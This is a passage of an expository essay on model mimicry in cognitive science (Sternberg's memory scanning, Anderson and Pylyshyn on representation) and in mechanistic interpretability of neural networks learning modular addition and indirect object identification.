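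Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one after another, and that each comparison takes about 38 milliseconds. The base time covers whatever does not depend on the length of the list, such as perceiving the test digit and moving the hand. Corbin and Marquer (2008), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, describe the mechanism in this account. Each digit in the list has a location in memory, which is marked when the digit appears. A comparator then checks the test digit against every marked location at a constant rate.

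The scan also seemed to be exhaustive, continuing to the end of the list even after finding a match. If people stopped at a match, a "yes" answer about four digits would need 2.5 comparisons on average instead of four, and the line for "yes" answers would rise half as steeply as the line for "no" answers. But for lists of two or more digits, the two slopes were nearly the same. Sternberg granted that continuing after a match looks wasteful, but he suggested that checking for a match after each comparison might take longer than finishing the list.

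Sternberg also considered whether people might make all the comparisons at once. If every comparison took exactly the same time, a longer list would take no longer than a short one. If the times vary, longer lists do take longer, because people have to wait for the slowest comparison, but each added item adds less time than the one before. Suppose comparison times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 38 milliseconds, so a comparison is equally likely to finish in the next instant however long it has been running. The slowest of n comparisons takes 38 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) milliseconds on average. This is 38 milliseconds for one digit and 93 for six, an increase of 55, whereas Sternberg's line rises by 190. His argument used a more general upper bound, and the observed increase exceeded that too. But the bound assumes that the comparisons do not affect one another.

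### A parallel model with the same times

Parallel comparisons that share a limited resource would slow one another down. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) reports that several psychologists soon noticed that such models could produce Sternberg's straight line. He also describes showing in the early 1970s that serial and parallel models can each mimic how the other's response times increase with list length.

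A parallel system can mimic the timing of a serial one. Suppose a serial scanner completes comparisons at rate v, with exponential times, so that n comparisons take n/v on average. Now suppose a parallel system has the same total capacity v and divides it equally among the items it has not finished. With n items under way, each proceeds at rate v/n. The time until one of them finishes is also exponential, and its rate is the sum of the separate rates, n × v/n = v. The system then divides its full capacity among the remaining n − 1 items, so each speeds up to v/(n − 1) and the next one also finishes at rate v. Because the remaining time in an exponential process does not depend on how long it has been running, every stage starts afresh. The total time is the sum of n independent exponential times with rate v, exactly as in the serial scan.

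With 1/v = 38 milliseconds, both systems take 152 milliseconds on average for four items. Their times also have the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 76 milliseconds. This match depends on redistributing capacity to the remaining items as each one finishes. If each of the four items kept only its original quarter of the capacity, the slowest would take about 317 milliseconds on average, and the line relating mean time to the number of items would curve upwards.

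Townsend concludes that a rising straight line of response time against list length mainly shows that capacity is limited, which may be due to a serial process, a parallel one or a mixture. A flat line can be more informative, because a serial scanner could produce it only by speeding up every comparison as the list grew. He complains that researchers in 1990 still treated rising lines as proof of serial search. Some defended this as the simplest convention, but he thinks such a convention soon comes to be accepted as fact.

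The mimicry is a harder test than Turing machines for the claim that low-overhead simulation justifies shared concepts. The invariance thesis allows polynomial overhead, but here the overhead in time is zero. The two systems even pass through the same sequence of finished items if the serial scanner chooses its order at random. They differ in what happens between one completion and the next, and in the equipment this requires. The serial scanner needs one comparator and some way of stepping through the list, while the parallel system needs a comparator for each item and some way of sharing capacity among them. Townsend warns against overlooking this difference when the equations of parallel models turn out to be a special case of the serial equations, since a parallel machine made of "wires, gears or neurons" would still not work like a serial one.

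### Anderson's mimicry argument

John Anderson turned this kind of result into a general argument about representation in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978). Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed over whether mental images resemble pictures or consist of propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson argued that behaviour alone could not settle this disagreement, because a claim about a representation has testable consequences only when combined with a claim about the processes that use it.

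He divides a theory into an encoding process E, which turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, a process T, which transforms that representation, and a decoding process D, which produces a response. Let f translate each representation in this theory into one of a different kind, and let f⁻¹ translate it back. A rival theory can then use these processes:

E* = f·E, T* = f·T·f⁻¹, D* = D·f⁻¹

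In each product, the operation on the right is applied first. The imitating system translates its representation back into the original form, runs the original process and translates the result into its own form. The translations cancel, so D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(T(E(S))), and both theories predict the same response to every stimulus. Anderson requires f to be one-to-one and its inverse to be computable, which rules out a translation that discards distinctions or that no machine could carry out. To match response times as well, he assumes that the imitating system can run T faster than the original does and can translate quickly enough to match the original's timing. He thought too little was known about the brain to rule this out.

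Anderson's worked example comes from experiments in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. A picture theory might represent the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells, turn the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, and compare it with a stored grid. A propositional theory might list the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles that locate its main points. Rotation alters only some of those angles, so the propositional system can change those numbers directly instead of following the general method, which would reconstruct the grid, rotate it and describe it again at every step. Anderson argues that assuming an angle changes in small, slow steps is no more arbitrary than assuming a picture turns that way.

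In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) accused Anderson of five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. A propositional description may record that one line is longer than another but not by how much. If a picture of the same lines retains their exact lengths, no translation can recover them from the description. Anderson had excluded such cases from his theorem, so the objection does not invalidate the proof, but it does reduce the number of real disputes to which the proof applies.

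In the exchange that followed in 1979, Hayes-Roth and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn also objected that the imitator may need operations that the original does not. For example, a picture system might rotate all the cells of a grid at once, in 10 milliseconds, however fine the grid. An imitator that followed the recipe would have to translate, rotate and translate back within the same 10 milliseconds. If it translated one cell at a time, a finer grid would require more translations, and it would have to work faster to finish in the same time.

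Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979), but his original paper already contained a partial answer. The recipe proves only that some imitator exists, and another may be much simpler. The system that adjusts the angles is one example, and Anderson found that propositional model more plausible than the picture model it imitated. This is a good reply to the objection that the recipe's length counts against propositions. But the recipe is also poor evidence for propositions, since a system that redraws and rotates a grid at every step contains a picture. The system that adjusts the angles is a real rival to the picture model, but someone had to find it for this particular task.

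Anderson himself accepted that efficiency might narrow the choice. He pointed to INTERLISP, a programming language that added arrays and strings to the lists of its predecessor. Lists could already represent the same information, but were much less efficient to work with. Some experiments had suggested that people match complicated shapes as quickly as simple ones, but take longer to match verbal material when it is more complex. A system with a single propositional code could mimic this by processing verbal material more slowly than it was able to, an assumption he called outrageously inefficient. He found the efficiency argument for three separate codes (spatial, verbal and abstract) compelling, although a single code would be more parsimonious.

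### Strong equivalence and the functional architecture

Pylyshyn thought that psychologists should ask for more than correct predictions. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn (1998) remarks that if their only goal were to predict behaviour, much of the work would already be done, since we can predict how people will accelerate when they fall off a building. He wanted a standard for deciding when a model goes through the same process as a person.

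Strong equivalence requires two systems to share an algorithm as well as produce matching outputs. Pylyshyn tests for this by asking whether their use of resources varies in the same way across inputs. If people need more time for longer lists but not for larger digits, the model's steps should increase with the length of the list and not with the size of the digits. The model may run faster or slower than people overall. What counts as one step depends on the functional architecture, the fixed set of basic operations and memory facilities that the mind provides. In this sense, two systems share an algorithm if they carry out the same basic operations in the same order on the same kind of architecture.

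The serial scanner and the parallel system that divides its capacity among comparisons pass this test if only time is measured, because their times match for every list length. But they do not seem to share an algorithm, so matching times cannot be sufficient to show that two systems do. The difference in their number of comparators counts against them only if comparators are among the resources being compared.

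Whether the slope of Sternberg's line belongs to the algorithm or the architecture depends on the mind's basic operation. If that operation compares two digits and takes 38 milliseconds, a question about four digits requires a loop of four operations, taking 152 milliseconds in total, and the slope belongs to the algorithm. If the basic operation instead compares one digit with everything on the current list, using a fixed capacity, the algorithm has a single step for any list. That step takes 152 milliseconds for four digits, and the slope belongs to the architecture.

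Pylyshyn's test for whether a function belongs to the architecture was cognitive impenetrability, meaning that the function should not change with what a person knows or wants. If people checked the last digit on the list first after being told that it would probably be the test digit, the order of checking would belong to the program the mind runs. The test is less helpful for explaining the 38 milliseconds per digit. Sternberg found that practice with a list did not speed up the search, which suggests that something is fixed, but it could be either the duration of a comparison or the total capacity.

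Another approach is to require the same architecture to explain many tasks. *Beyond Single-Level Accounts* (Cooper and Peebles, 2015) discusses an experiment in which people asked about the symptoms of imaginary patients and learned to diagnose them. Three classes of model, one based on Bayesian inference, one on associative learning and one on hypothesis testing, all reproduced the main results, but the modellers had to give each class its own additional assumptions, such as noisy associations or a working memory that decays. An architecture specified in advance would limit such assumptions, because a memory that decays quickly in the diagnosis task would have to do so in other tasks too.

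In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller doubts that evidence of this kind can support a computational model whose types of state do not correlate with types of brain state. Many cognitive scientists had hoped to confirm their models without assuming such correlations. Buller's doubt is well founded when the evidence is a single curve of response times and the modeller can choose how long each basic operation takes. It is less convincing when experimenters can slow one part of a process and observe how the delay combines with a delay in another part.

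### Experiments that separate the models

In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) name three properties that researchers have often confused with the difference between serial and parallel processing: the stopping rule, dependence between comparisons, and capacity. A longer list puts a greater load on capacity, so Sternberg's experiment could not distinguish serial processing from limited capacity. Factorial experiments instead keep the number of items constant and make particular comparisons harder.

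Suppose that a person has two items to check and must check both before answering. An easy comparison takes 40 milliseconds and a hard one takes 60, with no random variation. The total times, in milliseconds, are then:

| | One after the other | At the same time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both easy | 80 | 40 |
| One hard | 100 | 60 |
| Both hard | 120 | 60 |

Each hard comparison adds 20 milliseconds in the serial system, but a second hard comparison adds nothing in the parallel system because it runs alongside the first. To measure the difference, researchers take the time with both hard, subtract the two times with one hard, and add the time with both easy. The result is 120 − 100 − 100 + 80 = 0 for the serial system and 60 − 60 − 60 + 40 = −20 for the parallel one. Townsend reports a proof that the result is negative for all parallel systems with independent comparisons when people have to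 finish every item.

In 1995, James Townsend and Georgie Nozawa extended this reasoning from average times to whole distributions. At each moment, they took the proportion of trials still unfinished in each condition and combined the proportions in the same way. In the serial example, between 80 and 100 milliseconds, only the trials with two easy comparisons have finished, so the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Between 100 and 120, only the trials with two hard comparisons are still running, and the result is +1. In the parallel example, the result is −1 between 40 and 60 milliseconds and zero at all other times. Real response times vary, which smooths these steps into curves. The serial curve still dips below zero and then rises above it by an equal area, while the parallel curve stays below. Neither shape requires the times to follow an exponential or any other particular distribution.

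Experimenters in Belgrade later applied this method to Sternberg's task. Five people memorised two nonsense syllables, such as MAL and FAS, and then judged whether a test syllable was one of them. Some comparisons were hard because a memorised syllable sounded like the test syllable and so took longer to reject. The experimenters analysed only the trials on which the correct answer was "no", since these require people to check both syllables. One person showed the serial pattern throughout, and another the parallel pattern. The other three appeared to be serial when the test syllable came 0.7 seconds after the list and parallel when it came two seconds after, as in Sternberg's experiment. Averaging the five would have made them look serial. Five people are too few to show how most people search a list of six digits, but their results do show that an average can hide differences in how people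 search.

The parallel system that mimicked Sternberg's line can also produce the serial pattern in this test. Suppose that harder comparisons need more work and that two comparisons share a fixed capacity, all of which goes to the remaining comparison once the other finishes. The total time is then the total work divided by the capacity. If the items need 40 and 60 units of work and the system performs one unit per millisecond, it finishes the easy item after 80 milliseconds and the hard one after 100. Its times for all the combinations match the serial column of the table. The proofs about parallel systems do not apply to it because they assume that making one item harder affects only that item's comparison. Here a hard item also delays the other by using part of the capacity for longer. A serial pattern therefore rules out independent parallel comparisons but not those that share capacity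 in this way.

Interrupting a search may reveal whether it is serial or parallel. A serial search stopped midway leaves at most one item partly processed, whereas a parallel search can leave several. Townsend describes a method in which participants give a second response about each item, so that partial knowledge can be detected from the pattern of accuracy. The results of a pilot experiment were compatible with the most permissive serial hypothesis but hard to reconcile with the stricter ones. Even this method cannot distinguish a parallel system from one that switches rapidly between items and does a little work on each. If a single processor switches items every millisecond, an observer who watches it for one millisecond will call it serial, but one who sees only its progress after a hundred milliseconds may reasonably call it parallel.

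### "Scan" and "compare"

Anderson agreed with people who feel that the distinction between two models becomes almost meaningless once their operations correspond exactly. The serial scanner and the parallel system that divides its capacity among comparisons correspond in this way only in their completed comparisons, so words that refer to completed comparisons apply to both. Both systems compare the test digit with each memorised digit, and both are exhaustive because they wait for every comparison to finish. Both also process about 26 digits per second.

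If "scan" means going through the list one item at a time, it describes only the serial system. A psychologist can use the word for both systems only in the weaker sense that every item gets checked. Similarly, 38 milliseconds is the "comparison time" only in the serial system, where a comparison lasts that long. In the parallel system with four digits, the comparisons all start together and finish on average after 38, 76, 114 and 152 milliseconds, so the average comparison lasts 95 milliseconds. There, 38 milliseconds is the average interval between completions, and no part of the system has to take 38 milliseconds to compare a digit.

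The word "compare" still applies when a parallel model replaces Sternberg's serial one, partly because both models assume that the test digit is compared separately with each memorised item. Some other parallel models combine the evidence from all the items before making any decision. A person who worked like this might strongly sense that the test digit was familiar without having matched it to any particular digit on the list. Whether "compare" is the right word therefore depends on whether people reach a separate decision about each item. We can't determine that from the slope of Sternberg's line, or by choosing between his serial model and the parallel model that mimics it.

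## Modular addition in multilayer perceptrons and transformers

Researchers can read and change every value inside a trained neural network, so disputes about its algorithm ought to be easier to settle than the dispute over whether Sternberg's students searched memory serially or in parallel. One much-studied test case is modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by n. On a clock face, where n is 12, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because 13 leaves a remainder of 1.

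Most of these networks are either multilayer perceptrons or transformers. A multilayer perceptron passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and usually applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. A transformer also contains layers like these, but they come after attention, which moves information between the positions of a and b.

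Researchers have given several incompatible descriptions of the networks that learn modular addition. Their disagreement matters for the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal solutions, whatever their architecture and initial weights. If the hypothesis were false even for a task as simple as modular addition, we could not expect an explanation of one large model to apply to another.

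With *n* = 59, a common choice, there are only 3,481 possible pairs, so a researcher can run a network on all of them. The networks are small, and mathematicians understand the task completely. As *a* runs from 0 to 58, the input to a typical neuron rises and falls in a regular wave, which a Fourier transform can identify by splitting the signal into waves of different frequencies. Memorising the training examples is not enough to succeed. In a well-known case summarised in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a small transformer trained on 30 per cent of the pairs eventually got all the others right.

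### Clocks and pizzas

Neel Nanda and colleagues trained that transformer, and described its algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their account later became known as the clock. The network places each number x on a circle at the angle wx, where w = 2πk/n and the whole number k is the frequency, so that x has the coordinates (cos wx, sin wx). It then adds the angles of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

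cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. It does this on several circles with different frequencies and adds up the scores.

The identities multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the tokens and multiply the information that passes forward. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what a transformer does if it cannot multiply this way. Their Model B had ordinary attention. In Model A they held the attention weights constant, so the layer could only add the two positions with equal weight, and the rest of the network was in effect a perceptron.

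Model A also places the numbers on circles, but it then takes the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On a clock face, 10 and 3, 12 and 1, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies towards half past twelve, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint between 12 and 1 lies in the same direction but almost at the rim, and the midpoint between 6 and 7 lies on the opposite side, towards half past six. In general, the midpoints for a given answer fall within two opposite slices, hence the name "pizza". Doubling the angle merges the slices. Half past twelve is at 15 degrees and half past six is at 195, and both become 30 degrees, the position of one o'clock.

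The perceptron layer can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the layer doubles angles by running it on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this treats the layer as a black box, and explains its inner working as a form of numerical integration. The scores are then:

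Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 and the midpoint between 2 and 8 are both the centre, so the midpoint can't be used to distinguish the sums 8 and 10. When n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still produce weak scores.

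Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. When they reduced Model A to a single circle, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and its accuracy for certain values of a − b fell to zero. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b, and was 100 per cent with three circles. For each isolated circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in Model A's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Marr had similarly distinguished two theories of stereo vision by where they fail.

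Zhong and colleagues drew the boundary between two kinds of transformer, with Model A on the same side as a simple perceptron. They also varied a setting called the attention rate, which mixes constant attention (at 0) with ordinary attention (at 1). As they raised it, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from pizzas to clocks. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate, and Zhong and colleagues suggested that this is because extra width benefits the perceptron layer more than attention. Some networks near the boundary may use a clock on one circle and a pizza on another.

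These results cover only part of what the networks learned. Among the one-layer transformers that solved the task, 34 per cent arranged the numbers in clear circles by Zhong and colleagues' criterion. Among those with two to four layers, between 6 and 12 per cent did. The others showed lines and looping curves, which the researchers did not explain.

### Matrices and cosets

Bilal Chughtai and colleagues tried to extend the clock to other tasks. The numbers from 0 to n − 1 with modular addition form a group, a set whose members combine according to certain rules. The reorderings of a list form another group, in which combining two members means performing one reordering after the other. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks represent each member of a group as a matrix and combine members by multiplying the matrices. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the clock is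 a special case of this method.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained under the same conditions on reorderings and found that they relied on cosets instead. Cosets are equal-sized classes into which a group divides. The numbers from 0 to 5, for example, fall into the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} by their remainders when divided by 3. In a group of reorderings, those that send the first item to the same place form a coset. By 2024, researchers therefore had competing accounts both of networks trained on reorderings and of networks trained on modular addition.

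### One algorithm for all of them

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that multilayer perceptrons and the transformers known as "clocks" and "pizzas" carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem lets us replace a sum with a large modulus by several sums with smaller ones. An example is 40 + 61 modulo 91, where 91 = 7 × 13. Modulo 7, both numbers leave a remainder of 5, and 5 + 5 leaves 3. Modulo 13, they leave 1 and 9, which add up to 10. The answer must therefore be in both the coset {3, 10, 17, 24, …} and the coset {10, 23, 36, 49, …}. The theorem guarantees that exactly one number from 0 to 90 is in both, because 7 and 13 have no common factor. That number is 10, which is the remainder of 101 after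 division by 91.

This method needs a modulus with suitable factors, and 59 is prime. To find something that works for any modulus, McCracken and colleagues begin with individual neurons. In their model, the input to a "simple" neuron is the sum of two waves of the same frequency f:

cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n)

The neuron responds most strongly when a = s and b = t, and it adds most to the score of the answer s + t.

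Neurons with different frequencies look unrelated until someone reorders the numbers. With n = 59 and frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours on the circle, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is one more than twice 59. Listing the numbers in the order 0, 7, 14 and so on, wrapping round at 59, turns the neuron's response into a single smooth wave. McCracken and colleagues call this normalising the frequency. After normalisation, sample neurons from a perceptron, a pizza transformer and a clock transformer look almost the same.

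An approximate coset is a run of neighbours in this new order. The neuron responds similarly to its members, but not identically as it does to members of an exact coset. With n = 66 and frequency 11, a neuron responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, so it distinguishes exact cosets. With n = 67 and the same frequency, every number has its own position on the circle because 11 and 67 have no common factor, but numbers 6 apart are neighbours and get similar responses.

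Model A shows how approximate cosets single out an answer. Its three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44, on which neighbouring numbers differ by 7, 20 and 4. If the correct answer is 30, it and its four nearest neighbours on each circle are:

| Frequency | Nearest answers |
| --- | --- |
| 17 | 16, 23, **30**, 37, 44 |
| 3 | 49, 10, **30**, 50, 11 |
| 44 | 22, 26, **30**, 34, 38 |

Only 30 appears in all three rows. On the circle with frequency 17 alone, the clock formula gives 30 a score of 1 and both 23 and 37 a score of 0.994, a difference that a little noise could reverse. With the three circles weighted equally, 30 has a total score of 3, and the next highest total is 1.94, for 10 and 50.

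### How many circles a network needs

The exact theorem never needs many smaller moduli, because a number n has at most log₂ n prime factors. McCracken and colleagues derive a similar limit for the approximate version. Their Theorem 4.7 concerns a network that uses m frequencies chosen at random and gives each the same weight. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every other answer by more than δm, provided that

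m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

If ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the second term in the numerator is zero, because ln 1 = 0, and the denominator is ln 31.4 − 1, or about 2.45. For n = 59, the numerator is 8.16, so m must exceed 3.3 and the network needs four frequencies. For n = 590, the numerator is 12.76, so m must exceed 5.2 and six frequencies are enough, only two more for a modulus ten times as large.

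The proof is closer to a heuristic estimate. It replaces each cosine with an approximation that is accurate only near the peak, and it simplifies a volume formula, which makes the requirement stricter than necessary. Without that last simplification, the estimated chance that four random frequencies would miss the margin for n = 59 is only about 6 per cent. The theorem also does not establish whether training will find a solution with so few frequencies.

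McCracken and colleagues trained perceptrons with moduli from 3 to 4,999, and clock and pizza transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013, including primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. In all three designs, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic function of the modulus. They also trained perceptrons and transformers with one to four layers under many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. After training, they replaced each neuron's input with the waves that fitted it best. For a large share of these combinations, every network tested still answered perfectly, so the waves captured what the neurons contributed.

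Some networks fit less well. One-layer perceptrons learn every available frequency (29 for n = 59) if each number has its own input unit and the network has no trainable embeddings, the lists of values that represent the numbers. Adding either trainable embeddings or another layer reduces the count to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. In deeper transformers, many neurons after the first layer carry waves that depend directly on a + b, which the formula for simple neurons does not include. Neurons in narrow networks often mix in a secondary frequency. About a quarter of the runs with n = 91 also contained "fine-tuning" neurons, which combine several related frequencies, but removing them barely changed accuracy in the one network where the researchers tried it.

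They did explain some of Zhong and colleagues' puzzling curves. Plotting two main directions of the embeddings against each other produces a circle if both come from the same frequency, and a looping curve if they come from different ones. The examples they present fit this explanation, which suggests that some of the networks that looked non-circular contained circles that the plots had mixed together.

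### How much the theorem explains

The claim that neurons respond to approximate cosets is weaker than it sounds. McCracken and colleagues present it as a theorem, but they remark that any neuron whose input is a wave will satisfy it. On a circle, a wave is positive along one continuous arc, and an approximate coset is such an arc. The definition even allows the arc to cover the whole circle. A definition this broad can make many systems look alike, so the real evidence of similarity is the finding that the neurons follow waves. That finding is substantial, since there is no reason to expect waves in a network that has memorised its training pairs.

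The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is also inexact. A remainder modulo 7 discards most of the information about a number below 91, and the remainder modulo 13 supplies what is missing. A circle with frequency 17 and n = 59 discards nothing, because all 59 numbers have separate positions on it. The other circles help by widening the gaps between the scores. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that a network could solve the task with a single frequency, though its margins would be poor. Using several frequencies is therefore more like combining several imprecise measurements of the same quantity than dividing a problem into smaller ones.

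The evidence on exact cosets is mixed. With n = 66, networks of all three designs favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, which McCracken and colleagues count as strong support for their account. With n = 91, perceptrons trained from 100,000 random starts showed no such preference, which they count as strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli. The results could both be true, because with n = 66, frequencies of 22 and 33 sort the numbers into only three and two classes respectively, and the networks needed fewer neurons for them, whereas the exact cosets of 91 come in sets of seven or thirteen. But if either result would support the account, then the account does not predict whether networks will favour exact cosets.

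### Which of Marr's levels it belongs to

The shared solution that McCracken and colleagues describe seems to belong to Marr's algorithmic level, which concerns a system's representations and the steps it carries out. In an appendix, they suggest that it belongs to the computational level, which concerns what a system computes and why. But at that level, every network that adds modulo n is already the same, and so is a printed table of sums. The approximate theorem also describes how the network finds the answer. The network represents numbers at several frequencies, finds which answers are plausible at each frequency, and adds up the results. McCracken and colleagues' comparison of the theorem to breadth-first search also supports the algorithmic reading, because breadth-first search is an algorithm for exploring a network of connections in order of distance, which programmers can implement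 with different data structures.

However, it is a coarse description of an algorithm. It treats everything that happens on one circle as a single step, whereas "clock" and "pizza" describe what happens within that step. Blass and colleagues used a chain of programs between a search and a table lookup to show how much depends on the choice of what counts as a step.

At this coarse level, the shared description predicts that the number of circles in a network should grow with the logarithm of n in both cases. Neither the clock formula nor the pizza formula determines how many circles there should be. The shared description also gives a reason to expect networks not to learn simply related frequencies together, since circles with such frequencies tend to favour the same wrong answers. With n = 91, perceptrons that had learned frequency 2 were indeed less likely to have learned 1 or 4.

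The shared description, however, does not predict which sums a network will get wrong when it keeps only one of its circles. The pizza formula implies that the errors will fall on nearly opposite pairs, as they did in Model A. The shared description also gives attention no particular role, so it provides no reason why changing the attention rate should have any effect. As McCracken and colleagues point out, it does not specify how many neurons a network needs for each frequency.

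### Whether the clock exists

In their first paper, these researchers accepted that clocks and pizzas were very different circuits but argued that both carried out the same abstract algorithm. Later that year, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), they argued that the circuits themselves are nearly the same and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

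They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's inputs form over all pairs (a, b). If each neuron's waves for a and b have the same phase, meaning that they peak at the same number, the inputs form a filled disc, as the pizza's midpoints do. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps a and b separate. Under the conditions of their theorem, the clock's plain circle cannot appear in the first layer.

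They then downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Models A and B. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the inputs to a group of first-layer neurons, and both showed the disc. Model B's neurons also responded most strongly when a was close to b, which researchers had taken to be a sign of the pizza algorithm. A perceptron that receives the sum of the two embeddings produced the disc as well. Only a perceptron that receives the two embeddings side by side produced the torus. By this measure, the main difference is between these two ways of feeding numbers into a perceptron, and both kinds of transformer resemble the perceptron that receives the sum.

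Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' statistics only partly support that conclusion. They trained hundreds of networks with n = 59 and compared where in the table of input pairs the neurons responded most strongly, using a measure that is zero when two distributions match. The two kinds of transformer were only about 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while each was about 0.2 from the perceptron with side-by-side inputs. They also used a measure from Zhong and colleagues that compares how strongly the scores depend on each of the two embeddings. On this measure, the two kinds of transformer were 0.78 apart, and the transformers with ordinary attention were only slightly further, at 0.97, from the perceptron that sums its inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues nevertheless describe the transformers as very close under all metrics.

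A result in their appendix could reconcile these findings. In transformers with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons carry an additional wave that depends directly on a + b, which is what the clock's multiplication would produce. Attention therefore does some of the multiplying, but too weakly to dominate the layer. On this reading, Model B mostly uses the pizza algorithm but also uses the clock to some extent. That would explain why its first layer looks like Model A's even though its final scores depend much less on a − b. Changing the attention rate would then change the mix of the two algorithms, and the sharp switch that Zhong and colleagues saw would partly reflect where they set the cutoff between them.

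### What imitation shows here

Any of these networks can imitate any other with little overhead, but that is not enough to justify describing them with the same concepts. A lookup table can also imitate them with little overhead. For n = 59, the table needs 3,481 entries, fewer than the 7,552 weights that a network uses just to embed the numbers as lists of 128 values. If low overhead were enough, "table lookup" would describe all the networks. Researchers reject that description because the networks correctly answer pairs they have never seen and fail in regular patterns when one of their circles is removed.

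The stricter version of the proposition, which requires one system to follow the other's steps, does better. The pizza's midpoint can't be recovered from the clock's intermediate result, because that result depends only on a + b, while the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on a − b. Going from the pizza to the clock is possible when n is odd, but the shortest midpoints have to be stretched to the length of the radius. For n = 59, this multiplies them, and any noise in them, by about 38. The scores that each circle contributes differ between the two algorithms only by the pizza's extra factor. So words like "frequency" and "circle" apply to both, and both can be said to add up evidence from several circles. "Multiplies" and "averages" each apply to only one of the algorithms, so deciding which word fits a given network requires examining its internals.

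Other researchers have mostly kept the separate names. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying the known addition algorithms but still distinguishes the clock from the pizza. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* explains its transformer as a clock. Researchers have also applied some of the shared vocabulary to other architectures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, learned to add numbers shown in images by combining waves according to the same trigonometric identities.

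*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that large language models also represent numbers on several circles at once, even for ordinary addition. But it also describes Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B, when asked which month comes six months after August, uses the same base-ten machinery as for ordinary sums rather than adding on a circle of twelve. It does this even though language models are known to have a circular representation of the months. Calling this model a clock because the months repeat every twelve would therefore misdescribe its method.

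## One task, two transformer families: indirect objects in GPT-2 and Pythia

Language models perform many tasks, so researchers usually compare their algorithms on one narrow task at a time. A popular task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". Mary is the indirect object of the verb, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. They have studied it in GPT-2, a family of transformers that OpenAI released in 2019, and in Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI built for studying how models change during training. The two designs are so similar that any difference between their circuits probably comes more from training than from what each design can compute.

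### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, the family's smallest model, does this task. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are separate attention operations with their own weights. On sentences built from 15 templates with random names, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent for the same model, probably because it requires the right name to outscore every other word, not just the wrong name.

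Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads responsible. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced a head's output with its output on another sentence with three unrelated names. The replacement affected only chosen routes from that head to later parts of the model. If Mary's lead over John shrank, the route mattered. They worked back from the output and found 26 heads of seven kinds. Together, these heads detect the name that occurs twice, direct attention away from it, and copy the other name.

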